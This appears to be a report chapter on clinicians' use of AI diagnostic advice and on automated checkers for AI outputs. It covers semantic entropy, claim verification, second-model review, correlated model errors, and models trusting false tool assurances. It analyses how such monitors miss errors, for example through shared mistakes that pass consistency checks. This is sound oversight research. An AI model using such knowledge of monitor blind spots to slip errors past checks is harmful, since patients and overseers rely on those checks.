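Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders directly. They gave 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with the doctor's. One group of 27 doctors gave each case to the AI straight away. The other 43 first wrote their own answers using ordinary reference sources, then pasted these into the chat with the case and could revise them. Graders who did not know which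 group each response came from scored it on a 19-point scale covering the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

Doctors who saw the AI first averaged 85%, and those who answered first averaged 82%. The difference of 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6) could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. It also took about a minute less per case, but this was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

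(The widely quoted figure of 75% for doctors with conventional resources does not come from a separate group. It is the average of the first answers from the doctors who answered first, so their rise to 82% includes whatever a second look would have gained them anyway.)

This gives little support for making doctors commit first. But the trial measured average scores, and the case for committing first is about what happens when the AI is wrong. Among the doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. There is no such count for the other group, because those doctors never recorded what they would have said on their own.

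Committing first plausibly raises both the catch rate and the spoil rate, since people tend to defend an answer they have written down whether or not it is right. If it raises the catch rate by Δc and the spoil rate by Δw, and the AI is wrong in a share p of cases, it lowers the final error rate only if

**p × Δc > (1 − p) × Δw**

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a change to the review raises the catch rate from 35% to 50% and the spoil rate from 8% to 10%. The change then reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 12% of cases.

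This may be part of the reason the earlier research conflicts. Everett and colleagues cite radiology studies in which readers anchored on the AI's findings when they saw them first. But a paper on explanations in radiology cites research in which diagnostic suggestions clearly improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, and had little effect if they saw them afterwards. Both can be true if early advice is more influential. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which clinicians who weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams in which one handed the case to the other. Both of Everett's workflows probably count as weighing the two together.

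An expert who answers first can also influence the AI's answer. In a sample of cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's list included all three diagnoses a doctor had first written down. It did in 1 of 29 cases when the AI had not seen the doctor's answers, and in 14 of 29 when the doctor had pasted them in. The setup instructions told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but this evidently didn't prevent the influence.

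An AI that has read the doctor's answer is a much weaker second opinion. If a doctor is wrong in 25% of cases and an independent AI in 10%, both are wrong in 2.5%. If the AI instead repeats the doctor's answer in half of all cases, both are wrong in nearly 14%, and in most of those cases the doctor sees agreement and has no reason to look again. The example illustrates the danger but doesn't estimate its size, because matching lists of diagnoses don't prove that the model copied errors at this rate. The doctor can easily prevent such copying by writing her answer where the AI can't read it.

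Doctors may also not try very hard on a first answer if they know they can change it. In the kidney disease trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, clinicians who were about to see GPT-5's suggestions did worse on their first answers than clinicians who had no AI (25.4% against 37.2%), although randomisation should have made the groups about equally good. The AI group also took no longer overall, despite having an extra step. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and it may be partly chance, but it would make sense if some clinicians had put down a placeholder, which is no safeguard against errors, and waited for the AI.

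Another approach is to show the AI's output only when the doctor is unsure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposed this. His team gave AI assistance to 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found no average improvement, because the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. Showing it selectively would avoid much needless influence on easy cases, but a doctor who is confident and wrong would never see the advice that might correct her.

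### Reasons the reader can check

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI. Each of the other three groups saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

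Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Those who saw only the answer were 5.0 points more accurate than the control group, and those who saw the list were 2.5 points more accurate, but both differences could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

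The study's figures give little support to that explanation. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, 30.4% of the radiologists who read its reasoning gave the same diagnosis. Among those who saw only the answer and a few accompanying words, the figure was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether those words were accurate. There is no sign, then, that the reasoning made wrong diagnoses easier to reject. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists who read the reasoning agreed with it more than 90% of the time. Without the reasoning, agreement was as low as 81.2% when the accompanying words were inaccurate. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept right answers.

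The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the bare answer. That difference could account for as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 points that separated the two groups. In cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the advantage of reasoning was no longer significant. A hospital might well choose the format with reasoning because the model's answers are better, but it shouldn't expect experts to catch a larger share of its errors.

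The list of five did worst, with radiologists giving the same answer as its wrong first suggestion in 63.3% to 80.0% of assessments. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking about what is missing. The model was wrong on more cases in this format, and not necessarily the same ones, so some of the difference may come from the cases rather than the format. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a longer list protects against omissions.

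An explanation helps a reader verify an answer if it includes a claim that she can check against something other than the AI, and if the result of that check would probably be different when the answer is wrong. In an example from Everett and colleagues, the AI wrote that a patient had a fever. The participant looked at the case, which gave a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and pointed out the mistake.

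An explanation that would sound equally good in support of a wrong answer persuades an expert without helping her check the answer. For example, "The patient's age, pain and blood pressure are consistent with a heart attack" is true of the man with the aortic dissection, so a doctor could verify every word and be no closer to the right diagnosis. It would help her more to be told what a heart attack doesn't explain, such as pain that runs through to the back.

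Much of the other evidence on explanations concerns persuasion. *AI Consilium* summarises a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though a nontrivial number of the explanations contained errors. It also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what the AI had relied on did not restore their accuracy.

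### Sources that seem to support the answer

Links to sources should be the easiest kind of explanation to check. The best test of them so far is the 46-physician study in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, by Tirtha Chanda and colleagues. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks, answers questions, and cites the passages it relied on. For each multiple-choice question, the physicians first gave their own answer, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

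The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right ones to wrong. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering alone.

The published counts are enough to work out what happened when CORA was right and when it was wrong:

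| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing CORA | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 | 577 |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 | 31 |
| All | 736 | 521 | 608 |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians were right in 31 of 92 decisions, a catch rate of about 34%. That is below the rough estimate of 46%, because CORA's errors did fall on harder questions. The physicians alone got 52% of those right, compared with 73% of the rest. After seeing CORA's wrong answers, they changed 17 right answers to wrong ones and corrected none of their initial wrong answers. The spoil rate was 67 in 644, or about 10%.

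Chanda and colleagues then divided the decisions by whether the physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and the physicians had initially been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) if they saw no supportive citation, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they did. When CORA was right and the physicians had initially been wrong, they switched to its answer in 17 of 50 decisions (34%) without a supportive citation and in 93 of 121 (76.9%) with one.

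The counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. More importantly, the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Each physician judged the support herself, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her own answer might have been more likely both to judge a passage supportive and to accept CORA's answer, and the comparison can't show whether the citation or her doubt changed her mind.

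A citation that the physician judged supportive was real but fairly weak evidence that CORA was right. In the decisions where only one of them was right at first, it was CORA 84% of the time if the physician judged a citation supportive (121 of 144) and 67% of the time if not (50 of 75). The physicians reacted as if the evidence were strong, giving up their own answer in 75% of these decisions when they saw support and in 25% when they didn't. They abandoned 15 right answers of their own after seeing a citation that seemed to support CORA's wrong one, and rejected 33 of CORA's right answers for which they saw no supportive citation.

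A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the AI's answer is right. Chanda and colleagues call the false impression that it does "grounding miscalibration". They cite an experiment in which non-experts said they trusted an AI's answers more when the answers came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. They propose that products indicate whether a source proves an answer or merely matches its subject, and warn users when the search found little, though nobody has yet shown that this would help.

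In this study, the physicians had to look at and rate every passage before going on, with the relevant sentences highlighted. Doctors at work often don't open the sources, so developers whose product only supplies links can't count on even this much scrutiny.

### The effort of disagreeing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2,784-person experiment in which people corrected fewer AI errors when correcting them took work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the original paper, reports a more mixed result.

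The participants were online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures in tables from company reports. On each screen, they saw a figure "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. Half the participants could reject a figure with one click, while the others also had to find the right figure and type it in.

Those who had to type in the right figure let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer right ones. Overall, they were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. Perhaps the extra work of finding the right figure stopped some people from rejecting the AI's figure on a hunch.

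Whether an employer wants this effect depends on how often the product is wrong and which errors do more harm. If wrong answers are rare and mostly trivial, requiring a little effort to change them may usefully discourage needless changes. If one wrong answer in a hundred could kill someone, disagreeing should be at least as easy as agreeing. Hospital software does the opposite when it accepts a recommendation with one click but requires a written reason for overriding it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether a suggestion is wrong and another supply the correction. In a hospital, the doctor could reject a recommendation with one click and refer the case to a colleague.

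The effort mattered less than the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. A review screen can't make up for a reviewer's failure to understand the question, which is a reason to use experts.

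These participants had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies of experts doing something close to their usual work than in studies of online workers. Doctors may therefore put up with more effort than these participants did, at least early in a shift.

### Training

The most favourable result for AI-literacy courses comes from the team in Pakistan that ran the planted-error trial, in which trained doctors still missed many of the errors. In the team's other trial, doctors with a language model far outscored doctors without one. Bentegeac and colleagues describe that trial as following an AI-literacy curriculum, but it compared doctors with and without the model, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the course.

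Practice with generative AI may also matter. Everett and colleagues used the same cases as an earlier trial in which ordinary GPT-4 had not clearly improved doctors' scores. They credit their customised version for the better result. But only 8% of their doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, and this difference could also explain some of the improvement.

None of these trials compared how trained and untrained doctors handle wrong advice. An employer needs that comparison before paying for a course as a safeguard. One that can't train everyone at once could easily run the test by choosing at random who trains first, then giving both groups the same outputs, some with planted errors, and counting how many errors each group catches and how many correct outputs it spoils.

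One count could easily fall while the other rises. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on a task in which people first identified something themselves and then saw an AI's advice. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public (3.9% versus 9.0%), but their training and experience did not seem to make them similarly more willing to accept right advice. In both groups, rejecting right advice was the more common mistake. A course that consists mainly of stories about chatbot disasters might well teach doctors to distrust right answers as well as wrong ones.

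Even after a good course has taught a doctor how often chatbots are wrong, she doesn't know which answers are wrong. The course doesn't give her time to open a guideline, and it can't teach her enough cardiology to notice what an answer about the heart has left out. It could perhaps teach her to distinguish a passage that proves an answer from one that merely mentions the disease, since the physicians who used CORA often confused the two. This exercise would take an afternoon, and a hospital could test it with the same planted errors.

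### A procedure for one clinical question

The man with chest pain can serve as the example. A doctor wants a chatbot's opinion on his diagnosis before she treats him.

1. **She writes down her leading diagnosis and looks at the hospital's short list of dangerous causes of chest pain.** The note takes a few seconds and gives her something to compare with the AI's answer. The list matters more. It includes aortic dissection whether or not she or the chatbot thinks of it, so it guards against omissions.

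2. **She opens a new conversation and enters the findings, but not her own diagnosis.** The AI in Everett's trial drifted towards the doctors' answers when it could see them. She includes the details that don't fit her diagnosis, because the AI can't take account of pain running through to the back if nobody mentions it.

3. **She asks for one diagnosis, the findings it rests on, and any findings it doesn't explain.** She can compare each of these with the patient's record. Asking for one diagnosis avoids a ranked list, which did badly in the radiology study, and asking about unexplained findings invites evidence against the answer. (This last request is a reasonable guess. Spitzer and colleagues didn't test it.)

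4. **If the AI disagrees with her, she finds the fact on which the disagreement turns and checks it outside the chat.** That may be a test result, or a passage in a guideline that she opens herself. For a passage, she asks whether it would read the same if the AI's answer were wrong. A general description of how doctors treat heart attacks would, so it shouldn't change her mind.

5. **Whether or not the AI agrees, she rules out the dangerous causes on the list before giving a treatment that one of them would make deadly.** Agreement is reassuring only if the two opinions are independent, and the same misleading symptoms can fool both. Here she orders a scan of the aorta before the blood thinner. This is the step that would save the patient if everything before it had failed.

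6. **She records her final decision and one line of explanation, whether she accepted the AI's answer or rejected it.** If only rejection required a reason, tired doctors would have an incentive to accept. The record also lets the hospital compare first and final answers later and see how often the AI changed them for the worse.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, and the evidence for some steps comes from a single study. It probably takes several minutes, while the slower order in Everett's trial added only about one. A doctor asking about the usual dose of a common drug can reasonably skip most of the procedure, ask the AI first and check the dose in a reference. In an emergency department, she may not have several minutes even for the man with chest pain. If she can manage only part of the procedure, she should look at the list and order the scan, neither of which involves the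 chatbot.

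## How an AI checker finds doubtful outputs

A doctor can't spend several minutes checking every chatbot answer, so it would help to know which ones need checking. An AI checker scores how doubtful each output looks and flags those that score above a threshold set by the provider or the hospital. The score can be based on the model's own confidence, its answers when asked the same question repeatedly, a comparison of the output with a record, or a second model's review.

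### What a flag is worth

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A checker flags 80% of the wrong outputs (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the correct ones (its specificity). It therefore flags 40 wrong outputs and 95 correct ones, and misses 10 wrong ones. Only about 30% of its 135 flags mark real errors.

The checker produces many false flags despite its respectable figures because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so flagging even a small share of the right ones adds up. It is still useful, since 1.2% of the 865 outputs it doesn't flag are wrong, compared with 5% of all outputs before checking.

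If p is the AI's error rate, s is the sensitivity and t is the share of right outputs that the checker flags, then

**share of flags that are right = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)t)**

If the AI were wrong 20% of the time, two thirds of the same checker's flags would be right, compared with about 7% if the AI were wrong 1% of the time. If a seller tests the checker on a set in which half the outputs contain planted errors, 89% of its flags will be right, but the buyer will see a much lower share on the ward, where errors are rarer.

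Moving the threshold trades false flags for misses. The middle row below is the checker just described, and the other two rows show what it might do at other thresholds:

| Threshold | True flags | False flags | Wrong outputs missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 96% of wrong outputs, 30% of right ones) | 48 | 285 | 2 | 14% |
| Middle (80%, 10%) | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% |
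| High (50%, 2%) | 25 | 19 | 25 | 57% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one catches 8 more errors but adds 190 false flags, or about 24 for each extra error caught. The extra checking is worthwhile if the errors are missed aortic dissections but not if they are spelling mistakes, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide how serious a missed error would be.

Researchers often summarise a checker's performance across all thresholds with a figure called the AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing at random scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1.

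### The model's own confidence

The easiest confidence score to get comes from the model that wrote the answer. A checker can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or compute a score from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote.

In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) tried both on a narrow task. A language model and radiologists read the same reports of heart CT scans and sorted the narrowing in each coronary artery into one of six categories. The model's category differed from the radiologists' for 110 of 1,077 arteries, usually by one category.

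The most informative score was computed as the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two choices at the point where it was least sure. A small gap suggests doubt. If the model gives one choice 52% and the next 41%, for example, the gap is 11 points. When the researchers split the arteries at the median gap, the uncertain half contained 69 of the 110 errors. But it contained nearly half of the right readings too, so only about 13% of its readings were wrong, compared with 10% overall. The gap's AUC was 0.580. The model's stated confidence was more weakly related to its errors than the gap was.

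Facts about the case were far more useful than confidence scores. A statistical model that used only the reported narrowing, the amount of calcium and the artery involved had an AUC of 0.805. Adding the gap raised the AUC to 0.862. A hospital that knows which kinds of case its product gets wrong could probably build a better checker from that knowledge than from confidence scores alone.

The model's confidence also didn't help identify misleading reports. Some patients later had an invasive examination of their arteries, which is more reliable than CT. In 29% of those arteries, its result differed from the CT report on whether there was a serious blockage, and these differences were no more common when the model was uncertain about its reading of the report than when it was confident. The radiologists had also annotated 42 of the arteries where the results differed, and the model had read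 the report correctly for 38 of them. Its confidence about what the report contained was therefore justified, even though the report or the scan behind it was wrong.

### Repeated sampling

Word probabilities can also mislead in free text, because a model may be unsure whether to write "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing, while being entirely sure of the diagnosis. Semantic entropy, published by Farquhar and colleagues in 2024, measures uncertainty about the meaning. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes it as readily usable as a safety gate, since it needs no retraining and works with different models. It also needs only the model's answers, so it works on products whose sellers keep the probabilities private.

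For the man with chest pain, the steps might go as follows.

1. The checker asks the chatbot for a diagnosis ten times, with a setting that lets the answers vary.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" do. "Heart attack" and "heart trouble" don't, because heart trouble could be something else.
3. It counts the groups. Say that six answers mean heart attack, three mean aortic dissection and one means a clot in the lungs.
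4. It computes the entropy, where x is the share of answers in each group:

**entropy = −Σ x log₁₀ x**

Here that is 0.6 × 0.222 + 0.3 × 0.523 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.39. If all ten answers had meant the same thing, the entropy would be 0, and if all ten had meant different things, it would be 1. A threshold of 0.3 would flag this case and a threshold of 0.6 would not. (Studies use different logarithms and numbers of answers, so a threshold from one may not suit another. *HalluScan* (2026) gets round this by dividing the entropy by its largest possible value.)

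The flag would be useful here, because three of the ten answers named the disease the doctor needed to consider. She would learn more from seeing the three groups than from the score.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.842 for the method on biomedical questions answered by Gemma-7B, a small model. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.790. On arithmetic word problems the difference was much larger, 0.841 against 0.573.

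Results for stronger models are less encouraging. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested semantic entropy on clinical questions with GPT-4.1 and two smaller OpenAI models. The scores were well calibrated, meaning they matched the models' accuracy on average, but they separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to flag.

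Longer outputs need a different version of this check, because two discharge summaries will never mean exactly the same thing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores one claim at a time. Its method generates 25 fresh answers to the same prompt and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. If the answers disagree about a claim, the claim gets a high uncertainty score.

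These methods all detect instability in a model's answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy catches only a subset of false outputs, called confabulations. These are roughly the ones a model makes up differently each time. An invented citation often varies in this way, but a mistake about which drug treats a disease may not.

### Checking claims against a record

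A checker can also compare an output with something outside the model. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) did this for summaries of hospital stays. The system splits a summary into statements and the patient's record into facts. For each statement it retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version. A language model then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record.

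In one example, a summary stated that a patient had been put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure, so the system labelled the statement as not supported. A tired doctor could easily have missed the error, since the patient did have both septic shock and a breathing tube.

For summaries written by a language model, the best version of the system agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. *One note in three* (2026) cites 93.2% from a later publication. These are probably the best figures for any checking method on medical text, but they are weaker evidence that the system catches errors than they seem, because most statements in such summaries are true. In the breathing tube example, the system marked 27 of 30 statements as supported,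 so a checker that approved everything would have agreed with it on 90%. The clinicians also agreed only about a third of the time on statements that at least one of three had marked "not supported". A buyer should ask what share of wrong statements the checker catches, and who decided that they were wrong.

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their system treats the record as true, including old mistakes copied from note to note, and can't detect what a summary leaves out. It also did worse on summaries written by doctors, who know things from the bedside that aren't in the record. A checker of this kind will therefore tend to flag details that doctors add themselves.

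Another limit, more important for diagnosis, is that checking claims catches errors in a summary far better than errors in an opinion. The chatbot's reasons for diagnosing a heart attack would all match the man's record, but the diagnosis is new, so no earlier record can confirm or refute it. Software that looks up legal citations has the same limit.

Some systems add other comparisons. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a system that also checks timing, which would catch a summary that lists a fever as resolved before discharge when it lasted until discharge. The system also checks for facts in the record that are missing from the summary. This can find omissions, but a good summary deliberately leaves out most of the record, so the system needs a way to identify which facts matter.

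*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) used an automated claim checker on doctors' replies to patients, which a language model had rewritten to sound more empathetic. Two urologists who had not seen the checker's results flagged 32 of 163 replies as possibly fabricated or inaccurate. The checker had found at least one suspect fact in 29 of those 32, a sensitivity of about 91% when measured against the urologists' judgments. The checker's usefulness also depends on how many of the other 131 replies it flagged.

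### Review by a second model

The most flexible method is to have a second model read the output and report any problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes from AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. (Fox works at Composo, which runs AI reviewers.) The team copied notes they had verified against the transcripts and put one error into each copy. They added or altered something in 202 copies and removed a fact from 293.

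Eight versions of the AI reviewer were tested, which differed in the instructions, the form of the answer and the number of votes. When the error was an addition or alteration, they scored the flawed note below the same note without the error 79% to 94% of the time. When the error was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

A hospital has no error-free copy of a note to compare with, and the results were worse on single notes. The best of the eight versions flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of perfect notes, a difference that could be due to chance. On a separate set of physician-labelled medical texts, some with substitution errors, the same version flagged 51.3% of the incorrect texts and 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 outputs had substitution errors, it would flag about 26 of them, along with about 95 correct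 outputs.

Telling the reviewer to look for missing information did not make it better at distinguishing wrong texts from right ones. On the physician-labelled texts, adding a demand for completeness to the prompt raised the share of wrong texts flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the share of right texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the researchers set the reviewer to flag 10% of the right texts under each prompt, it caught the same share of the wrong ones with both, so the new wording had only lowered the threshold for flagging a text.

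Changing the task did help with omissions, because the question "Is anything missing?" gives the reviewer nothing specific to look at. Fox and colleagues had a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A chain of separate calls flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of perfect notes. A single long prompt with the same steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at a much lower cost. The researchers chose the thresholds for these results after seeing the data, and none of their thresholds carried over to notes from real products. Both methods also failed when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere. Even the best result missed more than 60% of omissions, the kind of error that audits of AI scribes find most often.

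For a diagnosis, the hospital's short list of dangerous causes can serve as the list of facts. The checker can take the causes one at a time and look for something definite, such as whether the answer deals with aortic dissection or a clot in the lungs.

AI checkers do well at ranking models, which sellers sometimes cite as evidence that the checkers can find individual wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had a model grade free-text legal answers from 15 other models, and it ranked them in nearly the same order as human experts did. But when a checker ranks models, its mistakes can average out over hundreds of answers, which doesn't happen when it must decide whether one answer is wrong.

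### Withholding an answer or passing the case on

When a checker flags an output, the product can warn the user, refuse to answer, or send the case to a person. The rule is usually a single cutoff. In *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026), a diagnosis whose entropy is above a threshold goes to a supervising component for further review before the user sees it.

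*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested withholding on 706 questions about medical images. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each question 15 times, computed the entropy of the answers, and discarded the questions whose entropy was above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on those that remained, but fewer than half remained.

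The published figures are enough to work out what the rule withheld:

| Model and threshold | Answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 207 | 171 of 341 (50%) | 36 of 365 (10%) |
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 372 | 262 of 341 (77%) | 110 of 365 (30%) |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 80 | 71 of 319 (22%) | 9 of 387 (2%) |
| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 207 | 161 of 319 (50%) | 46 of 387 (12%) |

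(The paper gives accuracies of 62.9% and 63.8% for the first and last rows, but its results for the two sets of images add up to 65.9% and 68.3%, which also match the gains it reports. The table uses the latter.)

The same threshold of 0.3 withheld 77% of GPT-4o's wrong answers but only 50% of GPT-4.1's, because GPT-4.1 answered more consistently, even when it was wrong. A hospital therefore has to set the threshold again when its supplier updates the model. Both of these models are now old, and a newer one would need its own threshold.

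Much of the gain also came from withholding answers to the questions that mattered most, which doesn't make the model any better at answering them. The images came with easy questions, such as which way the scan was sliced, and hard ones, such as what was abnormal. GPT-4o at the stricter threshold answered 11 of 125 questions about abnormalities and got 4 right.

Passing flagged cases to an expert lowers the number of errors only under a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose that outputs without a flag go through unchanged, and that the expert decides every flagged case herself, with an error rate of h on those cases. Then

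**final error rate = p(1 − s) + [ps + (1 − p)t]h**

This is below p, the error rate with no checker and no expert, only if

**h < ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)t)**

The right side is the share of flags that are correct, which was about 30% in the example with 1,000 outputs. If the expert errs in 20% of the 135 flagged cases, she makes 27 errors. Adding the 10 errors the checker missed gives 37, fewer than the original 50. If she errs in 35% of the flagged cases, the total is about 57, more than the hospital would have had without the checker.

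An expert could have an error rate of 35% on the cases a checker flags, even if she is far more accurate in her usual work, because checkers tend to pick out hard cases. A very accurate AI makes the condition harder to meet, because it lowers the share of flags that are right.

### Errors that checkers share

If two models are each wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25%, or 2.5 cases in 1,000. If their errors have a correlation of r, then

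**share of cases in which both are wrong = p² + r × p(1 − p)**

If the correlation (r) between the two models' errors is 0.5, both are wrong in about 26 cases in 1,000. The second model is therefore also wrong in more than half of the 50 cases the first model gets wrong. When both give the same wrong answer, a checker that looks for disagreement misses the error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 reflects the questions, because surprising events make everybody's forecast wrong in the same direction. The figure also may not carry over to medicine. Even so, consulting all three models was only slightly more informative than consulting one.

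*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If two models both erred at random, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they agreed substantially more often than that, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. The second pattern is a problem for buyers, who would naturally choose the two best models available.

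On the Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. These shared errors made voting less reliable. A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Some of this agreement has nothing to do with the models' training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that some wrong options attract everybody, so raw agreement has to be judged against how tempting each option is. Doctors in the Madrid trial likewise reached the AI's wrong diagnosis without having seen it. The cause of agreement doesn't change how much the agreement is worth, but it does matter for the remedy. Buying the checker from another developer may help with habits that models picked up from similar training data, but it won't help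 much when the patient's symptoms would mislead anyone.

Repeated sampling is the extreme case, because the checker is the same model. Among the 125 questions about abnormalities in the study by Wienholt and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered 31 consistently enough to pass the stricter threshold, but 28 of those answers were wrong. If the chatbot answers "heart attack" all ten times for the man with the torn aorta, the entropy is zero and the checker passes the answer with the best possible score.

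Independent information, such as a blood test, a legal database or a fixed list of dangerous diagnoses, protects against errors better than another opinion because it does not share a language model's mistakes. VeriFact worked fairly well even though it used the same Llama model to write the summaries and to check them, because the model was given specific entries from the record for the checking step.

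### When a checker relies on another tool

Developers often feed a checker the results of other software, such as a drug-interaction screen. The checker may accept those results too readily, much as a person would. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured this tendency in computer security, where language models audit code for flaws using an analyser that looks for missing safety checks.

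Eleven model configurations from four Chinese developers received pairs of code samples, one flawed and one repaired, along with notes from the analyser. Some notes were true. Others falsely described a missing check as present or an existing check as missing. A model could refute any of the false notes by reading the code. For example, one note cited a line as containing a check when it plainly did not.

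Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the share of flawed samples that DeepSeek's chat model detected from 75% to 64%. For two other models, the share fell by 19 points. False warnings did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration, and they raised the chat model's accuracy on repaired code from 67% to 79%, apparently because the warning led it to look for the check and find it.

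The chat model's answers disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked the model in a separate call to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances. So the model could recognise most false assurances, even though it may take more work to establish that something is absent, but it usually didn't check them when answering. Skitka's participants made a similar mistake when their aid gave no alert.

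Adding a sentence to the prompt did not reliably protect the model from false assurances. Rewording the assurances as claims that the model should verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the samples the researchers used to develop the idea, but on new samples the gain was about 7 points and could have been chance. Verifying the claims in a separate step, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, worked more reliably. On 300 new pairs, this raised the chat model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% without hurting its performance when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

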